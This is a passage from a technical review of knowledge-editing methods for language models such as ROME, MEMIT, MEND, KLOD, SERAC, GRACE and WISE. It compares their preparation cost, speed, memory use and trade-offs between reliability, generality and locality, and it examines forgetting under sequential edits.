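ROME and MEMIT, which papers often describe as ready to use, need no training but do need the key covariance matrix $C_0$. Computing it requires running the model on a large amount of Wikipedia text. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) times this step on one A6000 GPU. The standard procedure collects about 44 million keys per layer, which takes 6 hours per layer for GPT-J and 8 hours for Llama 2 7B. MEMIT edits several layers, so preparing for it takes 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama 2 7B. ROME edits only one layer, so it should need 6 or 8 hours.

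The operator needs to compute the matrices only once per model. They depend only on the model and the sample text, so one group can compute them and share the files. For a newly released model, someone has to compute them first.

### How many keys are enough?

The inverse of $C_0$ sets a minimum: the sample needs as many independent keys as a key has entries, $d_k$. With two-dimensional keys, the single key $(1,1)$ gives a matrix of four ones, which has no inverse. Adding the key $(1,0)$ gives

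$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one. MEMIT also adds the edit's own key before inverting, so a single edit needs at least $d_k-1$ from the sample. For GPT-J, $d_k$ is 16,384, and the usual 44 million keys are about 2,700 times the minimum.

Gupta and colleagues found that using only the minimum number of keys made edits worse. With twice the minimum, about 32,000 keys, scores on GPT-J were almost the same as with the full sample, for batches of 1 to 1,024 edits. Llama 2 7B needed more because its sampled keys overlapped so much that the matrix sometimes had no inverse in small batches. They fixed this by adding a small regularisation term. They recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the usual sample. If time is proportional to the number of keys, the 40 hours for Llama 2 7B would fall to about six minutes.

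This is a huge saving, but the evidence that it does not harm locality is weak. Gupta and colleagues measured locality with CounterFact's neighbourhood score, which can miss serious damage, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT showed. Gupta and colleagues also left sequential editing and general abilities to future work.

The shortcut is probably riskier for AlphaEdit, which they did not test. AlphaEdit edits along directions that the sampled keys hardly use, and a small sample makes more directions look unused than really are. A cautious operator could start with the small sample and compute the full statistics in the background.

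### Seconds per edit

Published times for GPT-J range from a hundredth of a second to several seconds per edit:

| Editor | Time per edit | Time for 10,000 edits | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.01 s | 98 s | not given with the times |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.17 s | 0.5 h | not given with the times |
| MEMIT | 2.7 s | 7.4 h | not given with the times |
| ROME | 4.4 s | 12.3 h | not given with the times |
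| MALMEN | 1.6 s | 4.4 h | A100 |
| MEMIT | 3.2 s | 9 h | A100 |
| AlphaEdit, with linked facts | 5.4 s | – | L40 |
| MEMIT, with linked facts | 5.7 s | – | L40 |

The times without a GPU come from the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, and the A100 times come from Shi and colleagues. The L40 times come from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, which reports 3.6 to 6.4 seconds per edit for MEMIT and AlphaEdit across three models. Each request in that paper includes linked facts to change or keep, so the L40 times cover more than a single fact.

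Of MEMIT's 7.4 hours, 6.5 went to finding the target hidden states for 10,000 facts and 0.9 to computing and inserting the new weights. Quoting only the second figure makes MEMIT look about eight times faster than it was. The first step could be much shorter, because Meng and colleagues searched for the hidden states one at a time, and a GPU can run many such searches together. ROME can't be sped up this way, because each of its edits starts from the model produced by the previous one.

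An average over 10,000 edits is also a poor guide to how long one urgent edit takes. The slowest step in the second part is inverting a large matrix, and in a batch that time is spread over all 10,000 facts. Editing a single fact would still require the full inversion, so it would probably take longer than 2.7 seconds.

The useful measure of an editor's speed is the time it takes per successful edit. MEND is by far the fastest editor here, but in Shi and colleagues' test, 10,000 MEND edits raised GPT-J's reliability on CounterFact only from 15.2% to 15.7%.

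### Peak memory

Storing a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 32 GB at four. Editing needs additional memory for gradients and intermediate results. The JNO study measured the peak on an L40, which has 48 GB, while each editor processed a batch of 100 CounterFact requests:

| Editor | Qwen2.5 1.5B | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 10.6 GB | 28.8 GB | 34.3 GB |
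| JNO | 12.9 GB | 30.2 GB | 34.7 GB |
| MEMIT | 13.4 GB | 31.6 GB | 36.3 GB |

Including more consequences of an edit takes more time and memory. Adding facts two steps away from each edit increased the time per edit for one version of JNO from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds and its memory use from 33.6 to 38.7 GB. Scores on the linked facts rose by only about half a point.

Preparing an editor can also take more memory than is available. Editable Training compares two sets of parameters, which for an 11-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter would alone take 88 GB. It also needs gradients for the whole network, even if later edits will change only the last layer. MEND needs neither, but Mitchell and colleagues still had to halve the numerical precision to fit that model on their largest GPU. They estimated the model's full-precision memory use by doubling the half-precision figures. They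 also note that gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, could reduce Editable Training's memory use. It would make training slower.

### UltraEdit's speed and memory

In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce preparation, editing time and memory together. Their method runs the model forwards and backwards once for each request and records a hidden state and a gradient. It rescales both using running averages over all edits so far, then solves a least-squares problem for the weight change. Most of the saving comes from not having to train an editor, process a Wikipedia sample or search repeatedly for a value, which takes MEMIT up to 25 gradient steps for each fact.

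Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit is more than seven times faster than the previous best method and uses less than a quarter of the GPU memory. The speed comparison covers 20,000 zsRE edits on three models, and the memory comparison uses Mistral 7B. They also describe UltraEdit as the only method that can edit a seven-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer GPU.

The 24 GB figure is plausible, since a 7B model takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. The word "only" is doubtful, because localised fine-tuning should fit on the same card. Fine-tuning a single $W_{out}$ matrix in Mistral 7B updates about 59 million weights, and their gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps would take about 0.7 GB.

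### Extra work on every query

Editors that change weights in place leave the model the same size, so it answers as fast as before. An added memory creates ongoing overhead. Gu and colleagues object that methods that add one route every query through the memory and keep one entry per edit, so storage grows in proportion to the number of edits.

By a rough calculation, this growth is minor at 10,000 edits but substantial at a million. If each entry in a GRACE-style codebook has a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, at two bytes per number, 10,000 edits take about 160 MB. Comparing one hidden state with all the keys takes 41 million multiplications, which adds only 0.6% to the roughly seven billion that a seven-billion-parameter model needs to process a token. At a million edits, the codebook would take 16 GB, more than the model, and the search would add almost 60% unless a faster index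 replaced the full comparison.

Prompts start to require a lot of computation sooner. If each new fact takes 15 tokens, putting 1,000 facts in front of every question adds 15,000 tokens to each one. Retrieving only the relevant fact avoids this but adds a search. MeLLo splits a question into steps, and each step needs a search and more generated text.

Even a small delay per query adds up on a busy system. For example, a hypothetical delay of 20 milliseconds over a million queries a day would add 5.6 hours of computing time each day, enough for more than 3,300 edits at six seconds each.

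### When preparation pays for itself

Suppose editor A needs 20 hours of preparation and 0.5 seconds per edit, while editor B needs 1 hour and 6 seconds. These numbers are invented. If neither slows down later queries, their total times are equal when

$$n=\frac{P_A-P_B}{t_B-t_A}=\frac{(20-1)\times 3600}{6-0.5}\approx 12{,}400 .$$

A and B have both taken about 21.7 hours after 12,400 edits. B takes less time for fewer edits than that, and A takes less for more. An operator who makes ten edits a day would need about 3.4 years to reach 12,400, and would probably have replaced the model by then, which means preparing again. Loading 50,000 corrections at once takes 27 hours with A and 84 with B.

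The published figures allow a similar comparison for GPT-J, though only a rough one because the GPUs differ. MEMIT needs 36 hours to compute key statistics, while MEND trains in under 24 hours, so MEMIT takes longer in total from the first edit. Gupta and colleagues' recommended sample would cut those 36 hours to about eight minutes. MEMIT would then take less total time for up to about 32,000 edits, assuming that MEND needs the full 24 hours. The smaller sample would therefore make MEMIT faster overall for nearly every realistic workload, even before counting MEND's failed edits.

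### Why published timings are hard to compare

Numerical precision can distort comparisons of editing time as much as differences in hardware can. Shi and colleagues report that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 9 hours with MEMIT and 3.3 hours with their own editor, JEEP, which changes the same six layers and two more. They ran JEEP at half precision but kept MEMIT's original settings, which use full precision for at least the key statistics. On LLaMA 7B, both editors ran at half precision and each took 3.6 hours, so most of JEEP's apparent advantage on GPT-J probably comes from its lower precision.

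Shi and colleagues probably copied some of their other times from the MEMIT paper. For GPT-J, they list 98.25 seconds for MEND, 12.29 hours for ROME and 0.48 hours for fine-tuning, exactly the figures in that paper, and two separate runs are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a second. These times may therefore not come from their A100. This could explain why ROME seems to take three times as long on LLaMA 7B (37 hours) as on GPT-J, a model of similar size.

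A fair report of an editor's cost would state:

- the GPU, the numerical precision and the model, with all the compared editors run on the same machine
- the preparation time, the data it requires, and whether a new model version means starting again
- the time for one edit alone as well as the average in a batch, with the batch size and the number of linked facts
- the peak memory during preparation and during editing, next to what the unedited model needs just to answer questions
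- the delay per query with, say, 100, 10,000 and a million stored edits, if the editor adds a memory
- reliability, generality and locality from the same run that produced the times

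## How gains on one requirement cost another

Most editors have at least one setting that controls how strongly they edit. A stronger edit is more likely to succeed and to hold when the question is rephrased, but it usually disturbs other answers more, and limiting that disturbance often takes extra time. Comparing results at different settings shows how much an operator has to give up on one requirement to gain on another.

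### MEMIT's λ

In MEMIT, the setting is $\lambda$, which multiplies the covariance of the old keys. The two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME and MEMIT shows its effect exactly. ROME's full edit there moves the output for the edited key by $(2,0)$, and the total squared disturbance over the five stored keys is 3.2. MEMIT makes the same edit on a smaller scale. The share of the wanted change that it achieves is

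$$\frac{1.25}{\lambda+1.25},$$

and the disturbance is 3.2 times the square of that share.

| $\lambda$ | Share of the wanted change | First entry of the output (1 before, 3 wanted) | Squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 2.85 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 56% | 2.11 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.22 | 0.04 |

Because the disturbance scales with the square of the change, weakening a nearly full edit is worthwhile at first. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the change by 40% and the disturbance by 64%. If the new answer becomes the top answer halfway to the target, the edit is just as reliable at $\lambda=1$ but would fail at $\lambda=10$.

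Generality usually falls before reliability does. A rephrasing produces a slightly different key, so it receives only part of the change. If it receives 80%, then at $\lambda=1$ its output moves 44% of the way, compared with about 55% for the edit prompt. If the answer flips at the halfway point, it changes for the edit prompt but not for the rephrasing.

The right $\lambda$ also depends on the batch size. Meng and colleagues multiply an average over old keys by $\lambda$, so their usual value of 15,000 gives the old facts about as much weight as 15,000 new ones. That is far more than the weight of ten new facts but comparable to that of 10,000, so a $\lambda$ tuned on a small batch will protect old facts less well in a large one.

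### Loss weights and step sizes

The training loss in Editable Training includes a weight on locality, $c_{loc}$. When Sinitsin and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, drawdown fell from 0.86% to 0.65%, but the network's test error before any edit rose from 6.31% to 7.19%. On 10,000 test images, drawdown fell by an average of 21 images per edit, while the unedited network got 88 more images wrong. The higher weight is therefore worse for a single edit. If edits add to the error, the total after one edit is about 7.8%, compared with 7.2% at the lower weight.

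Improving locality can also make edits slower and less reliable. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method from continual learning, penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. Adding it to RMSProp edits of the ordinary network reduced drawdown from 1.77% to 1.24%, but it also lowered the success rate from 100% to 98.1% and raised the average number of steps per edit from 3.11 to 4.03.

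In the translation experiment, a lower learning rate made edits less damaging, and almost the only drawback was that they took longer. Sinitsin and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. With a learning rate of 0.001, an edit to the specially trained model lowered BLEU by 0.35 and took 3.07 steps. With 0.0003, it lowered BLEU by 0.17 and took 5.5 steps. All the edits succeeded, and quality before editing was the same. The lower rate probably does less damage because the editor stops as soon as the desired translation ranks first, and smaller steps overshoot that point by less.

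### KLOD's probability threshold

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such stopping point built into its loss. The loss $-\log p$ keeps falling as the probability $p$ of the new answer approaches 1, so training goes on strengthening an edit that has already succeeded. It also doesn't matter to the loss which other answers lose probability. *KLOD* (August 2026) changes both things. For each token of the new answer, its loss is

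$$\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)+0.6\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is zero once $p$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85. In the second, $q_0$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for all the other tokens before and after the edit, rescaled to add to 1. Suppose the model gives Starmer 0.60, Sunak 0.20, Burnham 0.05 and everyone else 0.15. After an edit that raises Burnham to 0.85, the second term is zero if the others share the remaining 0.15 in their old proportions, with about 0.095 for Starmer, 0.032 for Sunak and 0.024 for the rest. A further KL term, with weight 1.2, keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the old ones.

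The researchers compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, the localised fine-tuning method described earlier, and with OVERTONE, another fine-tuning editor. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and measured locality by whether the model still made the same predictions as before. These are the results in percent:

| Editor | Generality | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
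| LocFT-BF | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| OVERTONE | 58.1 | 1.8 | 42.5 |
| KLOD, $\alpha=0.85$ | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| KLOD, $\alpha=1$ | 62.4 | 19.5 | 57.7 |
| KLOD, $\alpha=0.85$, without the KL terms | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |

Reliability was at least 99.7% for LocFT-BF, OVERTONE and KLOD at $\alpha=0.85$, so a test of reliability alone would not have distinguished them. But the locality of the two older methods had collapsed. LocFT-BF also lost 20 points of capability, although Yang and colleagues had measured almost no loss after 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same model.

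Within a single method, raising $\alpha$ from 0.85 to 1 increased generality by 15 points but reduced locality by 25 points and capability by 3. Lowering $\alpha$ helps only up to a point, because many edits fail below about 0.4.

KLOD at $\alpha=1$ is better than LocFT-BF in all three columns, so LocFT-BF's lower locality brought no gain on the other measures. On Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on generality (68.1% compared with 55.2%) and locality (29.5% compared with 8.1%) even at the normal threshold.

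The last row of the table shows that the improvement comes mainly from the KL terms, since the threshold alone raised locality by only 0.2 points over LocFT-BF. A version of ordinary fine-tuning with its own stopping threshold and the same kind of KL terms, tuned to about the same generality as KLOD, reached 37.5% locality, compared with KLOD's 44.8%. Comparing editors at equal generality is much more informative than comparing them at their default settings, where higher locality may only reflect a weaker edit.

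One drawback of KLOD's method for preserving locality is slower editing, because it also has to compute the unedited model's probabilities. It took 0.37 seconds per edit on these CounterFact requests, compared with 0.16 for LocFT-BF.

### Radii and cut-offs in added memories

Editing methods that leave the model's weights unchanged need a test for which questions an edit applies to. A more inclusive test improves generality but can reduce locality, so these methods have the same trade-off as MEMIT in another form.

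SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced as a successor to MEND, makes the test explicit. It stores each edit as text and adds two small networks to the model. For a new question, SERAC works in three steps:

1. A scope classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the question falls within its scope.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a "counterfactual model" reads the question together with that edit and writes the answer.
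3. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

Suppose the stored edit makes Andy Burnham prime minister, and the classifier scores "Who runs Britain now?" at 0.62, "Who was prime minister in 2010?" at 0.48 and "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" at 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Downing Street question gets the old answer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.44 corrects that but also sends the 2010 question to the counterfactual model, which may answer "Burnham". No cut-off gets both right because the classifier scores the 2010 question higher than the Downing Street one, so only a better classifier can fix this.

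The examples used to train the classifier therefore matter more than the cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues included difficult examples both in and out of scope. After an edit to the class of USS *Lawrence*, for example, a true-or-false question about its old class is in scope, while a question about the class of USS *Sumner* is out of scope. The counterfactual model also limits generality because it is much smaller than the model it replaces and has to work out the consequences of the edit on its own.

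GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Aging with GRACE*, 2022) needs no such training examples. It finds the replacement value for each edit with 100 steps of gradient descent. Each stored hidden state, or key, has a radius, and GRACE uses the replacement value only when a question's hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest key.

Each entry's radius starts at a preset size and can change when a new edit is close to an old one. If both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to cover the new prompt and adds no entry. If their answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between their keys.

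Hartvigsen and colleagues say that a larger starting radius in GRACE makes edits more general but interferes more with unrelated inputs. They confirmed this on a question-answering model with only 60 million parameters. A larger radius gave better answers to unseen rephrasings and needed fewer entries, while a small one best preserved the model's original accuracy. At one late layer, edits with a small radius did not carry over to rephrasings at all, presumably because rephrasings were no longer close together there. GRACE also made queries to this small model take 1.32 times as long.

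The second set of weights in WISE is $W'$, an edited copy of $W_{out}$ in one layer, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, call the side memory. To choose between the two matrices, the router computes

$$\lVert (W'-W)\,k\rVert$$

for the key $k$ that a question produces. This is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output. In ROME, a large value for an unrelated question is damage. WISE treats it as a sign that the question concerns an edit, and training pushes the value up for edit prompts and down for unrelated text.

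The threshold is the lowest value among the edit prompts so far. If three edits have values of 15, 12 and 9, the threshold is 9, and a rephrasing with a value of 8 gets the old answer. A fourth edit with a value of 6 would lower the threshold to 6 for every edit, so that rephrasing would pass, but so would any unrelated question with a value of 7.

To limit conflicts in the side memory, WISE divides a stream of edits into groups, trains each on its own copy with a random selection of weights, and then merges the copies. The paper describes the conflict between reliability, generality and locality over many edits as an "impossible triangle". Its results for single zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B show that all three can be high at the start, at least on that dataset's easy locality questions:

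| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Elastic Weight Consolidation | 96 | 95 | 2 |
| DEFER, which resembles SERAC | 68 | 58 | 56 |
| GRACE | 99 | 36 | 100 |
| ROME | 85 | 80 | 99 |
| MEND | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| WISE | 98 | 92 | 100 |

GRACE applies an edit to little beyond the exact prompt, while fine-tuning changes nearly everything. Wang and colleagues present WISE as overcoming the "impossible triangle", so the name describes a pattern in earlier editors, not a proven limit. The QAEdit results also showed that WISE is far less reliable when the model writes full answers without help.

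### Ten editors compared

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* compares ten editors on Llama 3 8B, each with 2,000 facts from one dataset. "Same token" is the top-1 overlap on control questions. All figures are percentages:

| Editor | Reliability, CounterFact | Generality, CounterFact | Same token, CounterFact | Reliability, zsRE | Generality, zsRE | Same token, zsRE |
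|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 99.8 | 89.7 | 74.4 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 42.7 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 92.3 | 61.2 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 13.1 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 91.6 | 62.4 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 13.8 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 80.2 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 46.2 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 92.3 | 88.4 | 46.0 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 44.1 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 46.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 32.6 |
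| RLEdit | 57.8 | 51.5 | 2.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 1.7 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 40.6 | 2.0 | 53.1 |

WISE had the highest locality but the lowest reliability. Its reliability on zsRE was only 2.5 points above the unedited model's 38.1%, so its high locality is little evidence of how well it separates edits from other facts.

The trade-off between EMMET and MEMIT is more useful. On CounterFact, EMMET scored 9.4 points higher than MEMIT on generality and 2.4 higher on reliability, but the share of control questions that kept their top token was 2.4 points lower. Here too, generality changed far more than reliability. With its added stabilising term, EMMET's formula is the same as MEMIT's except for the multiplier on the old keys, so a smaller $\lambda$ may explain much of the difference in results.

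PMET and AdaEdit gained another two or three points of generality on CounterFact, but with a much larger drop in unchanged tokens, at least 12 points. On zsRE they were worse than EMMET in every column. AlphaEdit was worse than MEMIT in every column on both datasets, despite its projection.

The test made its edits in single batches, which may have suited MEMIT and its close relatives better than AlphaEdit, RLEdit and WISE. Those three are meant for edits that arrive over time, and Wang and colleagues report 77% reliability for WISE after 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 2 7B.

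The ranking of editors by unchanged tokens was nearly the same on both datasets, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.97 (1 means identical rankings, and values close to 0 mean unrelated ones). $\tau$ was 0.28 for exact matches with the reference answers and −0.09 for the more common scores (the neighbourhood score on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE). An editor's rank by either of the last two measures on one dataset therefore poorly predicts its rank on the other.

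### How a combined score can mislead

Many papers combine the requirements into one number. *KLOD* uses the ordinary average, *HoReN* (2026) uses the geometric mean, and Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which for three scores is

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}.$$

The choice of mean matters most when an editor fails badly on one requirement. An editor with 99% reliability, 95% generality and 5% locality has an arithmetic mean of 66, a geometric mean of 36 and a harmonic mean of 14. An editor that scored 66% on all three would have the same arithmetic mean, even though it would behave very differently.

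The KLOD results for CounterFact on Llama 3 8B contain real cases of this. The published score averages reliability, generality, locality and capability. Here it is next to the harmonic mean of the same four numbers:

| Editor | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 63 | 57 |
| LocFT-BF | 50 | 7 |
| AlphaEdit | 45 | 30 |
| None | 41 | 2 |
| UltraEdit | 30 | 16 |
| ROME | 9 | 3 |

An unedited model ranks above UltraEdit and ROME on average score because its locality is perfect. LocFT-BF ranks second on the same measure despite a locality of 1.9%. The harmonic mean instead ranks AlphaEdit second and the unedited model last.

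The harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, which may be low for reasons unrelated to editing. Before any edit, GPT-J answered only 27.0% of zsRE's unrelated questions correctly. An editor that stored every fact perfectly and changed no other answer would therefore score 53. MEMIT's score of 51 after 10,000 edits is almost the maximum.

An operator can avoid these problems by setting a minimum for each requirement and then comparing the editors that meet them all. If the minimums on CounterFact are 99% reliability and 70% unchanged tokens, only EMMET qualifies among the ten editors. With minimums of 95% and 75%, PRUNE, MEMIT, NAMET and RECT all qualify, and the operator can choose among them by speed.

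### A theorem about overlapping facts

A better method can improve two requirements at once, as KLOD did, but perhaps not without limit. In May 2026, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, stated a theorem that perfect locality and perfect generality are incompatible once a model stores more facts than its keys have dimensions. Keys must then overlap, a condition known as superposition. For $n$ facts in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha=n/d>1$, the theorem says that an edit which changes one value by exactly $\delta$ disturbs the average other value by at least

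$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $c$ describes how strongly the keys overlap.

A two-dimensional example shows the central idea. Let the stored keys be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the edited key be $(1,1)$. An update $\Delta$ that leaves the outputs for both stored keys unchanged must have $\Delta(1,0)^\top=0$ and $\Delta(0,1)^\top=0$. Adding these gives $\Delta(1,1)^\top=0$, so the edit does nothing. The same holds whenever the edited key is a weighted sum of keys that the editor must protect.

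Guo's statement of the theorem omits that last condition, which is essential. A counterexample has four keys in three dimensions, one along the first axis and three spread evenly around the plane perpendicular to it. There are more keys than dimensions, and their overlaps satisfy Guo's assumption, yet an editor can change the output for the first key by any amount without affecting the outputs for the other three. The proof has a gap because it requires a lower limit on the overlaps, while the assumption sets an upper one.

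In real models, the sampled keys do seem to span the whole key space, because the key covariance matrix that ROME uses is invertible. If so, any new key is a weighted sum of sampled keys, and any change to $W_{out}$ that edits the new key's output must also change the output for at least one sampled key.

The theorem also allows very small disturbances. With Guo's figures for Llama 2 7B ($d=4096$, $\alpha=2.1$ and $c=1.10$), the lower bound is 0.9% of the size of the requested change. A shift of 0.9% in one layer's output will rarely change an answer, so an edit can still be perfectly local in the sense that it leaves other answers unchanged.

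The average may be a poor guide to the damage, however. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, showed that a ROME edit with key $k_*$ shifts the output for another key $k_j$ by the requested change multiplied by

$$p(k_*,k_j)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, this factor is 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one. Hu and colleagues measured it in six families of models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3, and found overlap in every layer, though less in larger models. Most pairs of facts had a factor close to zero, but a few had a much larger one. This fits locality tests, in which an edit barely affects answers to random questions but often changes answers about closely related facts.

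In the theorem, "generality" requires only that the edit be exact for the fact's own key, which is closer to reliability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that edits which carry over to rephrasings must damage other answers. It also doesn't cover SERAC, GRACE or WISE, which don't apply one fixed change to every input. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* argues that poor generality comes partly from how researchers set up the task, since many different edited models answer the edit prompt correctly and the request doesn't specify which one the editor should produce. The paper also reports that edits made with several older editors generalised unexpectedly in the latest models when these were used as ordinary chatbots.

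Guo goes further and derives a budget, the number of edits after which an operator should retrain instead:

$$K^*=\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of an edit and $\tau$ the disturbance that the operator will tolerate. For Llama 2 7B, with $\eta=0.87$ and $\tau=0.1$, this gives about 13.

This budget is much less certain than the impossibility result. It rises from 6 to 19 as $\tau$ goes from 0.05 to 0.15. Guo chose 0.1 because larger disturbances lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, then used the same test to confirm the budget. The formula adds the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way, but the proof treats them as independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, which would raise the budget to about 160. Also, $d=4096$ is the length of the model's hidden state, but the keys that enter $W_{out}$ have 11,008 entries. With $\alpha=2.1$, Guo's model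 would store about 8,600 facts, too few to force those keys to overlap.

Guo's own measurements show a steady decline in retention, with no break near 13 edits. Llama 2 7B retained 99.1% of its other facts after one ROME edit, 90.8% after 10, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. Guo writes that retention with MEMIT stays above 90% until about 25 edits, but the paper's table lists 83.7% at 25.

The budget also can't be a general limit on editing. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch, with 96.7% reliability and 89.7% generality. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, though that is a weak test. When they inserted the same facts one at a time with ROME, reliability was 21.0% and accuracy on the unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

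## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits

MEMIT reached 96.7% reliability on 10,000 zsRE facts and ROME reached 21.0%, but the gap reflects how the edits were made as well as which editor made them. MEMIT received all the facts in one batch, while ROME received them one at a time. This difference matters a great deal, because MEMIT also ruins a model when it makes its edits one at a time.

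### Why a sequence differs from a batch

Every edit slightly disturbs the outputs for other keys. Suppose each edit shifts the output for some unrelated fact by 1% of that output's size. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, to about 10% after 100 edits and 32% after 1,000. If they all point the same way, the total reaches 100% after 100 edits and 1,000% after 1,000.

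Later edits also disturb earlier ones. Suppose a single row $w$ of the edited matrix starts at $(0,0)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix. The first edit is meant to produce an output of 1 for the key $(1,0)$, and the second an output of −1 for the key $(0.6,0.8)$.

- In a sequence, ROME first sets $w=(1,0)$. This moves the output for the second key from 0 to 0.6, so the second edit has to move it by −1.6 and produces $w=(0.04,-1.28)$. The second output is now exactly −1, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.04.
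- In a batch, an editor solves both equations together and gets $w=(1,-2)$, which gives both outputs exactly.

A sequence doesn't have to fail in this way. MEMIT's formula protects old facts through the covariance $C_0$ of their keys. If the editor added each new key to that matrix,

$$C_t=C_{t-1}+k_tk_t^\top,$$

it would treat every finished edit as one more stored fact. With fixed keys and values, editing one fact at a time would then give exactly the same matrix as one batch. Standard MEMIT leaves $C_0$ as it was, so it has no record of earlier edits. AlphaEdit does keep such a record.

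In a real sequence, however, the keys and values change, because the editor computes them by running a model that earlier edits have already altered. An edit to layer 3 also changes the keys that reach layers 4 to 8, including the keys of facts already stored there. In a batch, by contrast, MEMIT finds all its target hidden states on the unedited model.

### Ten thousand facts in one batch

In Meng and colleagues' test, the unedited GPT-J already gave 26.4% of the requested zsRE answers. It gave 21.0% after editing with ROME and 19.4% after editing with MEND, so both methods were worse than no editing. Fine-tuning reached 69.6%, probably because it trained on all the facts together.

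On CounterFact, they repeated the test with 17 different numbers of edits, from 1 to 10,000. MEND worked for one edit, was declining quickly by six and had lost all its effect before 1,000. ROME did well up to ten edits and was getting worse by 32. For small numbers of edits it even had better generality than MEMIT, with slightly lower locality. These are the results for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, in percent except for fluency, which measures how varied the model's word sequences are:

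| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME ruined the model, although its scores here look better than MEND's. The three percentage scores each compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no knowledge of the facts would get about 50% on each by chance. Fluency is nearly normal because it measures how varied the words are, and random words are varied too. The similarity between the model's text and relevant Wikipedia text fell from 29.4 to 3.3.

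MEMIT's batch of edits succeeded, but locality fell by almost 10 points, on a measure that tends to understate damage. The results were similar on GPT-NeoX, a larger model with 20 billion parameters, where reliability was 97.2% and locality fell from 81.6% to 70.8%. Mixing two kinds of fact in one batch, such as facts about people and facts about places, made little difference in tests with up to 700 facts.

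### Gradual, then sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested models throughout a sequence of edits, not only at the end. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no repeated subjects within a set, and inserted each set one fact at a time into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They checked each new edit and, every ten edits, counted how many earlier edits the model had lost.

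Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes made nearly all the new edits, but the model kept only a handful of earlier ones at any time. With MEND, the model forgot earlier edits almost at once. ROME lasted longer: at first, nearly every edit worked and the model forgot earlier edits slowly, while its scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the set, the model suddenly lost almost all the earlier ones. New edits also began to fail, and the model could no longer do simple language tasks.

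A single edit triggered each of these breakdowns. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit to an unedited model, it ruined that model too. Such a "disabling edit" moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. It still made the new answer more probable than the old one, so it would have passed a test of reliability alone.

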